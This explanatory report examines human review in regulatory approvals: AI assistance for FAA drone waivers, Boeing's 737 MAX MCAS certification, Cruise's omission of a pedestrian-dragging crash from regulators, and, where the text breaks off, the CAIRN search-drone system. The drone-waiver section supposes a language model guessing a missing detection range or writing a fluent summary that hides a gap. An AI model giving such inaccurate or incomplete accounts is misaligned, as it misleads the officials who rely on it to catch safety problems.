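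Every operation in the ratings test had all five fields filled in, so the test did not show how the assistant would handle an incomplete application. It also did not have officials decide real cases with the assistant's help, so it did not measure a catch rate.

### What to do with an incomplete file

Suppose a firm wants to inspect a power line with a drone that will fly beyond the pilot's sight. The application states that the drone can detect other aircraft, but not from how far away. An official can't judge the flight without knowing that range. If the drone and a helicopter approach each other at a combined 150 knots, detection at one kilometre gives the drone 13 seconds to get out of the way, compared with 39 seconds at three kilometres.

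The official could reject the application. This is quick for the office, but the firm has to apply again and may wait another 90 days, the FAA's target for a decision. Rejection makes sense for a two-sentence application, which would take longer to question than to rewrite, but less sense for a thorough one that lacks one number.

Asking the firm for the range would probably settle the matter. The official may not read the application for weeks, but software could prompt the firm for it before submission. If the firm never answers, the office can cancel the application.

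A language model could also fill the gap itself. If similar systems often detect aircraft at three kilometres, it might put that figure in the draft. The guess may usually be right. But if this firm's system reaches only one kilometre, even a careful official is unlikely to notice the error, because the application contains no figure to check it against, as it would if the model had summarised one badly.

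Software can safely fill in some missing facts by looking them up, such as the class of airspace at the flight's coordinates, as long as it shows the official the source. But the detection range of a particular drone has to come from the firm or from test results.

The software could instead pass the file to an official with the gap marked "detection range not stated". The official can then ask for the range, refuse the flight or permit a more limited one. The FAA already limits some permissions this way. An applicant who wants to fly at night but doesn't explain how to manage the extra risk may get a waiver for daylight only. For the power line flight, the official could require observers along the route until the firm supplies the range. Reviewing these files takes an official's time, so software should send the obvious gaps back to applicants first.

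### How a fluent summary can hide a missing fact

A summary can hide a gap in an application without containing a false statement. Suppose a firm writes that its drone carries a radar for detecting other aircraft and that the crew has completed the manufacturer's course. A language model might summarize this as "A trained crew will use onboard radar to avoid other aircraft." That seems to fully explain how the drone will avoid collisions, so the official may not think to ask about the radar's range.

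A duller format would make the gap obvious:

| Fact the official needs | What the application contains |
|---|---|
| How the drone detects aircraft | Radar, page 12 |
| Detection range | Not found |
| Crew training | Manufacturer's course, page 30 |

The table lists what the official needs to know, so it can show gaps in the application that a summary of the applicant's own text would not. Its rows could come from the FAA's safety questions. An item marked "not found" may be missing from the application, or the software may have missed the relevant page, so the applicant should get a chance to point it out.

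Immordino and colleagues propose an extra program that would check each sentence of an answer against the sources and flag any without support. That would help with invented facts, but it would not flag the summary about the radar. They also suggest checking for missing regulatory material before the model writes anything, and asking the user a question if any is missing, which is closer to what the power line application needs.

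### A warning from nuclear safety reviews

Nuclear regulators also make slow decisions from long documents. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) considers what could happen if AI summarized those documents and checked them against the rules. Reviewers might miss problems that the AI failed to flag (omission errors), and over months or years they might check less and lose practice at reading the original documents.

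Stein calls the paper's contribution "anticipatory" because nuclear regulators have so far made little use of AI in this way. Its evidence comes mainly from medicine, aviation and the military. In one study it cites, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. This supports the concern that bad advice can hurt more than good advice helps, but it doesn't show how often a nuclear or drone official would miss an error.

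Slow reviews also have advantages. Nuclear applications usually pass through several layers of staff, who have time to think and must give written reasons. Stein warns that written reasons offer little protection if reviewers merely copy them from the AI. Drone waivers may have fewer layers of review, since the FAA described a process in 2023 in which an analyst claimed each application and worked through it.

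Stein also points out that nuclear regulators have detailed guidance on how people work with automation, but use it to assess the companies they regulate. He recommends that they apply the same standards to their own use of AI. An aviation authority could do the same by requiring its software and staff to pass the kind of tests it expects of an operator.

### Faster decisions and unexplained refusals

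The best reason to use AI on waiver applications is to find missing information early. Missing information caused most of the refusals in 2018, and finding an unanswered question takes less judgement than deciding whether a flight is safe. Evans suggests that software could flag a gap when the application arrives, instead of weeks into the review. Mistakes would do little harm, because an applicant who gets a needless question can point to the answer.

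AI could also leave officials more time for unusual applications, though the FAA gives no figures for the time saved. Evans argues that software would make decisions more consistent by applying the same criteria to everyone. That depends on how officials use it, since two inspectors who type different questions about similar applications may get different advice. Software that consistently misread a rule could also give bad advice on every application involving that rule.

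Evans also worries that a model trained on past decisions would favour applications that look like earlier approvals and mark down new kinds of operation. If most past refusals were for missing information, the model might learn to recognize incomplete paperwork instead of dangerous flights. Applicants now use AI too, and a language model can turn two vague sentences into ten fluent pages without adding a fact. Software that judged applications by how complete they looked might rate the longer version higher.

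Outsiders would have trouble checking for such a bias. The FAA's public database includes approved waivers but not denied ones, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Part 107 Waivers*. Drone360 had to file a freedom of information request to obtain 1,656 denied applications.

AI tools can also invent citations or misstate what a regulation requires. These errors are among the easier ones to control because an official can look up the passage in the regulation, and the ban on citing AI as authority gives officials a good reason to do so. They also have to check that the passage supports the claim, since answers in the Swiss test were often not fully supported even when the search was correct.

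Refusals may be harder to correct. A firm needs to know which fact was missing or which rule its plan failed to meet, and Evans argues that it should also know whether AI influenced the decision and what the official asked it. Under the DOT policy, though, the department automatically deletes generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must save official records, but the policy doesn't specify whether those include an AI draft that an official read before refusing a waiver. A review can take 90 days, so the draft could disappear long before the firm receives its refusal. Auditors would also lose the original answer, which they need to measure the catch rate. The FAA could avoid both problems by saving each draft with the application before the official starts work.

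## Aircraft design approval: the Boeing 737 MAX and delegated findings

An airliner's design can change during the years it is under review, so somebody has to decide which parts of the review to repeat. While the FAA was reviewing the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing made one of the aircraft's automatic functions much more powerful. Some officials whose decisions depended on that function never heard about the change. Two of the aircraft later crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people.

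The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX could push the nose down without a command from either of the two pilots. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The approval of MCAS is therefore relevant to aircraft with no pilot aboard, and several inquiries have published enough for readers to follow the decisions step by step.

### Who makes the findings

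Before the FAA approves an aircraft design, someone has to find that each part of it meets the rules. US law lets the agency delegate some of these findings to qualified people outside it. At Boeing, a unit of company employees makes findings on the FAA's behalf. Each certification plan sets out how Boeing will show that part of the aircraft meets the rules, and for each plan the FAA either keeps the decision or delegates it to this unit.

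About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. These figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an inquiry by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA's engineers had to make the findings the agency kept and check Boeing's work on the rest. The FAA delegated about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans at first, and more later. Negroni's *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max* cites government charts that show Boeing's share rising from a third to nearly 90 per cent in three years.

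Most aviation authorities delegate because it gives them access to expertise they lack. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that heavy delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made the findings. These employees had to try to resolve concerns within their unit before involving the FAA's experts.

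### Four seconds for the pilot

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them higher and further forward. In a steep test turn at high speed, pilots felt the control column's resistance decrease as they pulled back, but FAA rules require a smooth response. Boeing added MCAS to correct this.

The company then had to consider what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it shouldn't. It assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognize the problem and three to react:

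*movement before the pilot responds* = 0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

Boeing expected pilots to cope easily with a movement that small. The design therefore relied on the pilot as a reviewer who would catch a wrong MCAS command within four seconds.

There was little evidence for the assumed pilot response times. They came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and how to respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported them, and it cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA about this, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report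 by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The safety assessment also relied on a questionable probability. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than one in ten million. The assessment assumed that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range only one time in a thousand, so MCAS itself could fail a thousand times as often:

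1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The inquiry's experts thought that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. The figure also gave no protection in the crashes, because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high and activated MCAS outside the rare condition Boeing had designed it for.

### The change that did not reopen the review

Flight tests showed that the MAX handled unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. Boeing extended MCAS to deal with this. The inquiry's chairman, Christopher Hart, said MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

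The MAX programme's leaders approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing told the agency that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope".

The Transportation Department's inspector general later investigated who at the FAA knew about the change. Flight-test staff knew, but according to Insurance Journal (2020), the official who approved the new manual told investigators that he or she did not. Courthouse News reports that certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training were also unaware. The information therefore did not reach some of the FAA staff who needed it for their decisions.

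Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the expanded version of MCAS. It had never flagged MCAS for a check of how crews would cope with it, so nobody designed tests for that. The FAA at first planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself but later delegated the review to Boeing's unit. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, and the detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

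Another gap came from the rules for modified aircraft. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 as a version of the 737, whose first model dates from 1967. For modified aircraft, reviewers examine the parts that change and the parts those changes affect. The sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air met neither condition, but they could affect MCAS, which used only one of the two at a time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that reviewers also examine anything that can affect a change.

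In 2015, engineers at Boeing and one of the company's employees authorized to act for the FAA raised concerns about MCAS relying on a single sensor. In 2016, staff questioned whether a pilot could counteract MCAS if it activated repeatedly. They did not tell the FAA about these concerns, and no rule specifically required them to.

### What the crews faced

In both crashes, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air accident, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes, says that a crew unaware of MCAS might have mistaken it for the speed trim system. That older function also moves the stabilizer automatically, but more slowly. The pilots were supposed to be the last check on MCAS, but their manual did not describe it.

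Both crews were also dealing with several other problems at once. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded from the preliminary accident reports that the approval process may not have anticipated such a workload. Boeing had assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, but the crews' actions did not match this assumption. In its own review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the stabilizer as separate safety issues.

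### Did Boeing hide MCAS?

The strongest evidence against Boeing comes from a 2013 meeting where employees worried that calling MCAS new could bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. One of the employees authorized to act for the FAA agreed to this plan. Boeing wanted to sell the MAX as a plane that 737 pilots could switch to without simulator training, which a new function might have required.

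Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that it "did not hide MCAS". It said its staff had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to regulators and customers over many years and had described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA some information about MCAS, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, said the company had left MCAS out of training material to avoid giving pilots more detail than was useful. Another Boeing executive later told the committee that pilots wanted more information and that the company would provide it.

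In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. The Boeing case concerns what the company said before the crashes, whereas in the Cruise case, covered in the next section, the company left out information after a crash.

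Critics and defenders largely agree that Boeing and the FAA followed the certification process. The committee's senior Republicans said so in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* and added that regulators and Boeing had to re-evaluate some of the assumptions behind their decisions. Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process. The committee's Democratic staff held that two crashes of a compliant aircraft model within five months showed that the system itself was flawed.

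### A trigger that depended on the manufacturer

The FAA relied on manufacturers to say which changes from earlier models were significant, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. Closer review therefore depended on the judgement of the company that would pay for it. Even an honest company could get this wrong, because its engineers would have to recognize that a change was important before anyone had examined it closely.

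A better trigger would use facts that leave less room for judgement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed that manufacturers report every functional change early, however minor the hazard seems, and that the FAA get directly involved whenever a design uses a control surface in a new way. An agency could also record the assumptions behind each approval and reopen it when one of them fails. For MCAS, such a record might have looked like this:

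| Early assumption or plan | What contradicted it | Review to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS acts only in steep turns at high speed | Boeing extends it to low speed | Safety assessment |
| A pilot responds within four seconds | A test pilot takes more than ten | Tests with airline crews |
| The pilots' manual describes MCAS | Boeing asks to remove the description | Pilot training, with the latest safety assessment |

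LAANC already does something similar when a height ceiling changes and the apps recheck upcoming flights. An airliner has far more assumptions to track than a map cell, and its manufacturer may change the design thousands of times. But software could compare each change with the recorded limits and send a person only the changes that exceed them.

Reopening the review might not have prevented the crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but it made that judgement after the crashes. FAA managers could also overrule their engineers. Managers accepted the design of the MAX's rudder cables, which debris from a broken engine could damage, although at least 18 FAA officials had recommended otherwise. When the FAA's Boeing office rejected the removal of lightning protection from the wings of the 787, Boeing appealed,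 and managers reversed the decision a week later.

Neither dispute involved MCAS, and managers may have good reasons to overrule specialists. But if a manager can set aside a specialist's objection without answering it in writing, the agency's check is weaker than one would expect from its procedures.

### What the 2020 Act changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, after several investigations that drew on whistleblowers from the FAA and the industry. The Act requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a function needed to control the aircraft or changes its path or speed. They must explain what the system is for and how it can fail. MCAS fits this description almost exactly. The requirement applies even if the FAA has delegated the findings.

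Manufacturers must also report later changes that would materially alter what they submitted. They judge which changes are material, but the FAA must set several milestones during the approval at which it checks whether a system has changed enough to count as new or unusual. These checks are the part of the Act that most directly addresses what went wrong in 2016, because they happen whether or not the manufacturer thinks a change matters.

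The Act keeps delegation but limits it. Before the FAA delegates any findings on critical design features, it must check the assumptions about human behaviour, which would include an assumption that pilots respond in four seconds. The FAA must also approve anyone a manufacturer newly selects to act on the FAA's behalf, and the Act penalises supervisors who interfere with their work.

The Department of Transportation inspector general's 2021 audit of the MAX approval found that Boeing's unit was still not set up to ensure its members' independence, and that the FAA had not yet begun to base its oversight of the unit on risk. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the audit's recommendations. Two, both concerning weaknesses that the MAX exposed, were still open in June 2026. One was to update the rule for modified aircraft to deal with new technology. The other was to improve the procedures of the FAA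 group that evaluates how crews will operate an aircraft, including by formally documenting its approvals.

### Part 108: from individual approval to declared compliance

For drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, the FAA wants to rely more heavily on manufacturers. According to Ryan, its proposed rule, Part 108, had been with a White House office since 10 July and was still not final on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes a Transportation Department official as saying that the public text was "very much what's coming", but details could still change.

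The proposal would replace the case-by-case exemptions that now limit these flights, as Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains. Its effect differs at each point in the pipeline:

| Decision | Under the proposal | Effect on human review |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The manufacturer declares that the drone meets standards the FAA has accepted | Moves mostly to the manufacturer and to whoever writes and accepts the standards |
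| Operator | The FAA approves operators for routine flights | Stays with the FAA, but removes the need for a separate exemption |
| Manoeuvre | Software flies the drone while a person supervises | Moves from flying to monitoring |

Trusting a declaration makes more sense for a delivery drone than for an airliner. A drone carries no passengers, so a design error usually does less damage, and a five-year review could outlast the product. Common standards also let the FAA examine a requirement once instead of debating it with each applicant. But the MAX shows that an aircraft can comply with the rules and still be unsafe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that this becomes more likely as systems grow more complex and interact in ways regulators did not foresee.

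The most disputed part of the proposal is its right-of-way rules. In some places, drones would have priority over crewed aircraft that were not electronically broadcasting their position. Exceptions include the airspace around busier airports, the most densely populated areas, and aircraft taking off or landing. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the original public comments addressed these rules.

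In effect, this makes yielding the default for any aircraft that does not broadcast its position. But a crop-spraying pilot can't yield to a drone they haven't seen. If the drone's sensors also miss the aeroplane, the supervisor may get no warning. Even with a warning, the supervisor may have only seconds to act. The FAA should measure how long supervisors take to notice and respond while watching a realistic number of flights, instead of repeating the assumption about pilots that proved wrong in the MAX.

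Software updates raise the same problem as the MCAS redesign. Suppose a manufacturer declares that its drone meets the standards, then changes the collision avoidance software to reduce unnecessary turns. If the manufacturer alone decides whether the old declaration still applies, the change may go unreviewed. A safer rule would require new tests whenever an update changes how far away the drone detects aircraft or how sharply it turns to avoid them. The manufacturer could run the tests itself, but it should have to send the results to the FAA before installing the update across its fleet.

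## Driverless car permits and the information Cruise left out

Driverless taxi companies, like aircraft manufacturers, supply much of the evidence that regulators use to judge them. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise staff met several government agencies about the crash the next day. By then, more than 100 people at the company had been told about the dragging, but some of the officials left the meetings without knowing about it.

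### Who approves a driverless taxi service in California

A company needs permission from two California agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing, first with a driver and then without one, and for deployment (operating on public roads outside a testing programme). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers. The two have overlapping jurisdiction, according to San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). US federal law relies on manufacturers to certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, according to *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.00*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopts those standards, collects crash reports and investigates possible defects.

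Cruise held DMV permits for driverless testing and deployment, and had charged for driverless rides in San Francisco since June 2022. On 3 October 2023 its staff were due to meet the DMV's director to discuss expanding the fleet there.

### The crash

At about 9:30 the night before, a woman stepped into a crosswalk against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped with her underneath.

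The car then moved again because, according to Cruise, its software had classed the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. It travelled about 20 feet with the woman beneath it and reached 7 miles an hour, according to the California DMV's (2023) suspension order. Pulling over after a minor scrape keeps a car from blocking traffic, but here the software had misidentified what the car had hit and where. Fortune (2024) reported that an internal investigation could not establish what Cruise's remote assistants saw that evening.

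### What Cruise staff knew by the next morning

The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the fullest account of the company's actions in a report that Cruise commissioned and filed with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. They did not interview any regulators, so the report is better evidence of what Cruise knew than of what officials saw.

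A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood on the road, and the pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. The car's full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, had been available since 2:14, but the system didn't notify anyone until it finished processing the rest of the car's data at 6:28.

Cruise's director of systems integrity worked out sooner that the car had moved, using data from the company's remote assistance centre. At 3:45 a.m. he posted in a chat channel with 77 members that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the movement was discussed. During the meeting, the chief operating officer messaged six other senior leaders about it.

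Those leaders were preoccupied with the news coverage, which wrongly blamed Cruise's car for the crash and didn't mention the Nissan. But Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, well after senior members of their team knew that it had moved again.

Early that afternoon, engineers asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it could improve how the cars detected people close by or underneath them. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided not to. The chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. The DMV could have disagreed, but it had no reason to consider the question because it did not yet know what the car had done.

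### What Cruise says it showed the agencies

Staff planned to play the full video at each meeting and answer questions about it. They did not plan to mention the dragging themselves, because they thought it would be clear from the video. The team preparing for the NHTSA meeting called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly" in its notes and drafted an answer in case anyone asked.

| Agency | What most Cruise participants say they showed on 3 October | Did they discuss the dragging? |
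|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | Video that cut out, then a full copy at 1:40 p.m. | No |
| DMV and highway patrol | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| City police, fire and transport agencies | Full video, without problems | Yes |

Cruise employees also said the CPUC declined an offer to see the video. The CPUC later accused the company of failing to give it complete information.

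At the NHTSA meeting, the employee playing the video had a poor internet connection at home. According to at least two participants, he paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. The remark was probably about the rescue, but it could have led officials to think the car had stayed still. A Cruise lawyer wrote to a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it received the full copy.

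Cruise staff openly discussed the dragging with the police, fire and transport agencies, which supports the company's claim that it had no plan to hide it. The discussion also shows that staff could explain what had happened, so the faulty connection doesn't account for their silence elsewhere.

### What the DMV says it saw

The California DMV's account differs. According to its suspension order, the video ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose any later movement. The DMV learned of the movement from another government agency, which the order does not name.

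Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video. A forensic check of the computer was inconclusive, and one Cruise participant agreed with the DMV that the full video was not shown. Some evidence supports the company's version, though it also comes from Cruise staff. They reported that when Cruise presented a different video on 13 October, a DMV official objected that it was not the one the DMV had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. Other interviewees had heard second-hand that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

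Even if Cruise did play the whole video, an official could easily have missed the movement. It appeared in one of nine small pictures, a few seconds after a shocking injury, and some of the officials reportedly had their heads in their hands. Quinn Emanuel accepted that nobody at Cruise told the DMV about the dragging, so it considered the dispute over the video irrelevant.

On 10 October the DMV asked for a recording from all nine cameras, starting 60 seconds before the car touched the woman and ending when police told the remote assistant to disable the car. Three days later Cruise instead presented a six-camera version, which left out the low front views that showed the impact and the movement most clearly. The officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it the same day.

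### How the written reports left out the dragging

Cruise also had to report the crash to NHTSA in writing within a day and update the report on the tenth day. The form required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a 2024 agreement with the company. Neither of Cruise's first two reports mentioned the dragging.

A paralegal drafted the first report and later said he hadn't known about the dragging. His draft went for approval to a deputy general counsel who had discussed the dragging that morning while preparing for the NHTSA meeting. The reviewers made small changes, such as replacing "launching the pedestrian" with "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the car's second movement, when it dragged the pedestrian.

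For the second report, Cruise's procedure made it easier to leave the text alone than to correct it, because the paralegal needed approval for an update but could decide by himself that there was nothing to update. He asked colleagues for news of the incident, particularly of the woman's condition. One replied that he had none, meaning no news of her condition, but the paralegal thought he meant the whole incident. He then filed a report stating that there were no updates, although *Forbes* had published an article about the dragging several days earlier.

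Some Cruise staff argued that the form covered only the collision itself. Quinn Emanuel disagreed because the instructions plainly include what happens after a crash. Cruise first described the dragging to NHTSA in writing on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

The DMV had its own crash form with space for a narrative, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars under a testing permit. This car was operating under a deployment permit, so Cruise sent the DMV only a form with insurance details. Under Cruise's interpretation, the DMV received less written information about a crash once it had approved a car for wider use.

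### Suspension, fines and an admission

On 24 October the California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. Its reasons were that the car's behaviour suggested the fleet could not respond safely to an injured pedestrian, and that Cruise's omission had made it harder for the agency to assess the danger. For the deployment permit, the DMV classed the omission as misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and, about a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday.

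In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Under the agreement, it had to submit a plan for better crash reporting and report every 90 days on matters including software updates and known traffic violations. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

Fortune reported in January 2024 that the CPUC case could also lead to a $1.5 million fine and that Cruise had offered $75,000. Cruise and the CPUC settled for $112,500 later that year.

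Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence it reviewed did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. So the law firm's finding about intent isn't conclusive, at least for the written reports.

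### Which rule would have exposed the gap?

An official with full power to suspend a permit can still miss a reason to do so. The DMV's officials depended on Cruise for the video and the explanation, and Cruise chose what to explain. The officials could ask for more, but they had no indication that the car had moved again after its first stop. The drone waiver official in the earlier example had the same problem, because the summary left out the fact that a detection range was missing.

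A mandatory field might have helped, but NHTSA already had one. It failed because a description can stop early and still read as complete. Narrower questions would make an omission harder:

| Question on the form | Correct answer for this crash |
|---|---|
| Did the car move again after it first stopped? | Yes |
| How far did it move? | About 20 feet |
| Was anyone touching the car or underneath it at the time? | Yes |

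The paralegal could not have answered these questions from the draft narrative, so he would have had to ask an engineer. If the company had answered "no" to the first question, the agency would have had a plainly false statement instead of an argument about how much a narrative should cover. But such questions only help with dangers that someone has anticipated, and a form that covered every possible danger would be so long that people would fill it in carelessly.

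Full recordings cover more, and this case provides evidence that they work. Cruise gave NHTSA the complete video about an hour before filing the report that left out the dragging. Cruise staff recalled an NHTSA official saying that the agency discovered the movement by watching that copy. NHTSA officials could replay the file, whereas those at the DMV meeting had to follow a video on someone else's screen.

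An agency should specify where a recording starts and ends and which cameras it includes, because a shortened video may otherwise look complete. The DMV specified both on 10 October, which gave its officials a clear standard for rejecting the six-camera version.

Software could also apply a simple test to the logs, sending a crash to an official whenever the car stopped after a collision and then moved again. The test would not depend on detecting a person under the car, which Cruise's car had failed to do. Many flagged cases would be harmless, such as a car pulling over after a scrape, so the official would still have to watch the video.

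Suspending a permit automatically until the file is complete would put the most pressure on a company, but the rule would first have to define "complete". On 3 October the DMV's officials thought Cruise had briefed them, so they would not have declared anything missing. If the rule had required the full recording within 24 hours of any crash with an injury, the DMV would have had it that night, ten days earlier than it did, or Cruise's permit would have been suspended.

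However, one failed upload could take every driverless taxi in a city off the road. A better default might limit the number of cars after the first missed deadline and suspend the permit after a second. For a crash like this one, a full recording with a deadline seems the best of the three remedies, because it depends least on the company recognizing what matters. Adding the narrow questions would take little extra work and would help the official know where in the recording to look.

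### California's 2026 rules

California adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. Some took effect at once, and others were to follow over several months. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the regulations expand crash reporting, require data on hard braking, system failures and immobilized cars, and set standards for remote staff. The DMV can now restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars operate. These powers would make the graduated penalty described above practical.

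Applicants for a deployment permit must describe a safety case for the car, like the one for drone flights. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires them to address a set of core safety elements and to justify in writing any they consider inapplicable. An official can therefore find some gaps by comparing the application with the list. But this requirement applies to applications, and Cruise already had its permits when it left out the dragging.

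The application must also include copies of the past year's crash reports to NHTSA. If Cruise had applied under this rule in mid-October 2023, the DMV would have received the two reports that left out the dragging, and the copies alone would not have given it an independent way to check them.

The definition of the car's data recorder is also weak, because it only requires storing sensor information for the 30 seconds before a collision. The car dragged the woman after the collision, so a recorder that met only this requirement could have missed it. Cruise's own cameras did record the dragging, but a regulator shouldn't have to rely on a company choosing to record more than the minimum. Requiring the recording to continue until the car has stopped for good and someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath would close this gap.

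The DMV may ask an applicant for any further information it considers necessary to assess safety. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), police can also issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Both powers are useful once an official suspects something. In the Cruise case, the DMV asked the right questions only after someone else told it about the car's movement.

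### The UK's offence of withholding safety information

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more of the responsibility on companies. It creates an *authorised self-driving entity*, the company responsible for how a vehicle drives itself, and provides for licensed operators of vehicles that have nobody on board in charge. These companies commit an offence if they give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or withhold safety information they must provide. A more serious version of the offence covers cases involving death or serious injury.

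The California DMV had to treat Cruise's silence as a misrepresentation, which a company might dispute if it had played a complete video without comment. The British offence directly covers withholding information, but a prosecutor would still need to show that the company had a duty to supply the particular fact. The detailed reporting requirements therefore matter as much as the offence. If they allowed a company to submit a video without explaining it, a case like Cruise's could lead to the same dispute.

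The more serious offence might not fit the Cruise case either. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose 2022 report led to the Act, intended it for missing information about a risk that later killed or seriously injured someone. Cruise's omission came after the woman's injuries, so it could not have caused them. The offence would have fit better if another Cruise car had dragged someone during the three weeks before the suspension.

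The Law Commissions also proposed a defence for companies that had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Cruise would have had trouble using it, since it let one paralegal decide that a report on its most serious crash needed no update. Having to prove due diligence might lead a company to require a second signature on any "no change" decision, which takes little effort. At Cruise, this would have given a lawyer another chance to notice the omission.

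No British court has tested any of this. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, after consulting on the detailed regulations. Those regulations could require companies to send, by a fixed deadline, the complete recording of any crash that injures someone, so officials would not have to guess what to ask for.

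## Search drones that decide when to ask a person

A drone looking for a missing child may find a clue that changes the search, so its software needs a rule for when to act on the clue and when to ask a person. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIRN, a research system with several such rules. CAIRN uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to interpret clues found by a group of drones and propose a new search plan. The paper reports results only from simulation.

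### From a red hat to a new plan

In one simulated mission, seven drones search for a girl in a red hat who went missing an hour earlier near a lake in the Rocky Mountains. The software gives a probability to each of five strategies: searching trails, waterways, shelters, the contours of the land, or the region around her last known position. It calculates these from the weather, the terrain and how lost people her age tend to behave. Small children usually stay close to where they were last seen, so the drones search that region first.

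Then a drone finds a red hat at the edge of the lake. Camera software identifies the object, and a model that can read images describes it. The language model handles the next five steps.

| Step | Result in the paper's red hat example |
|---|---|
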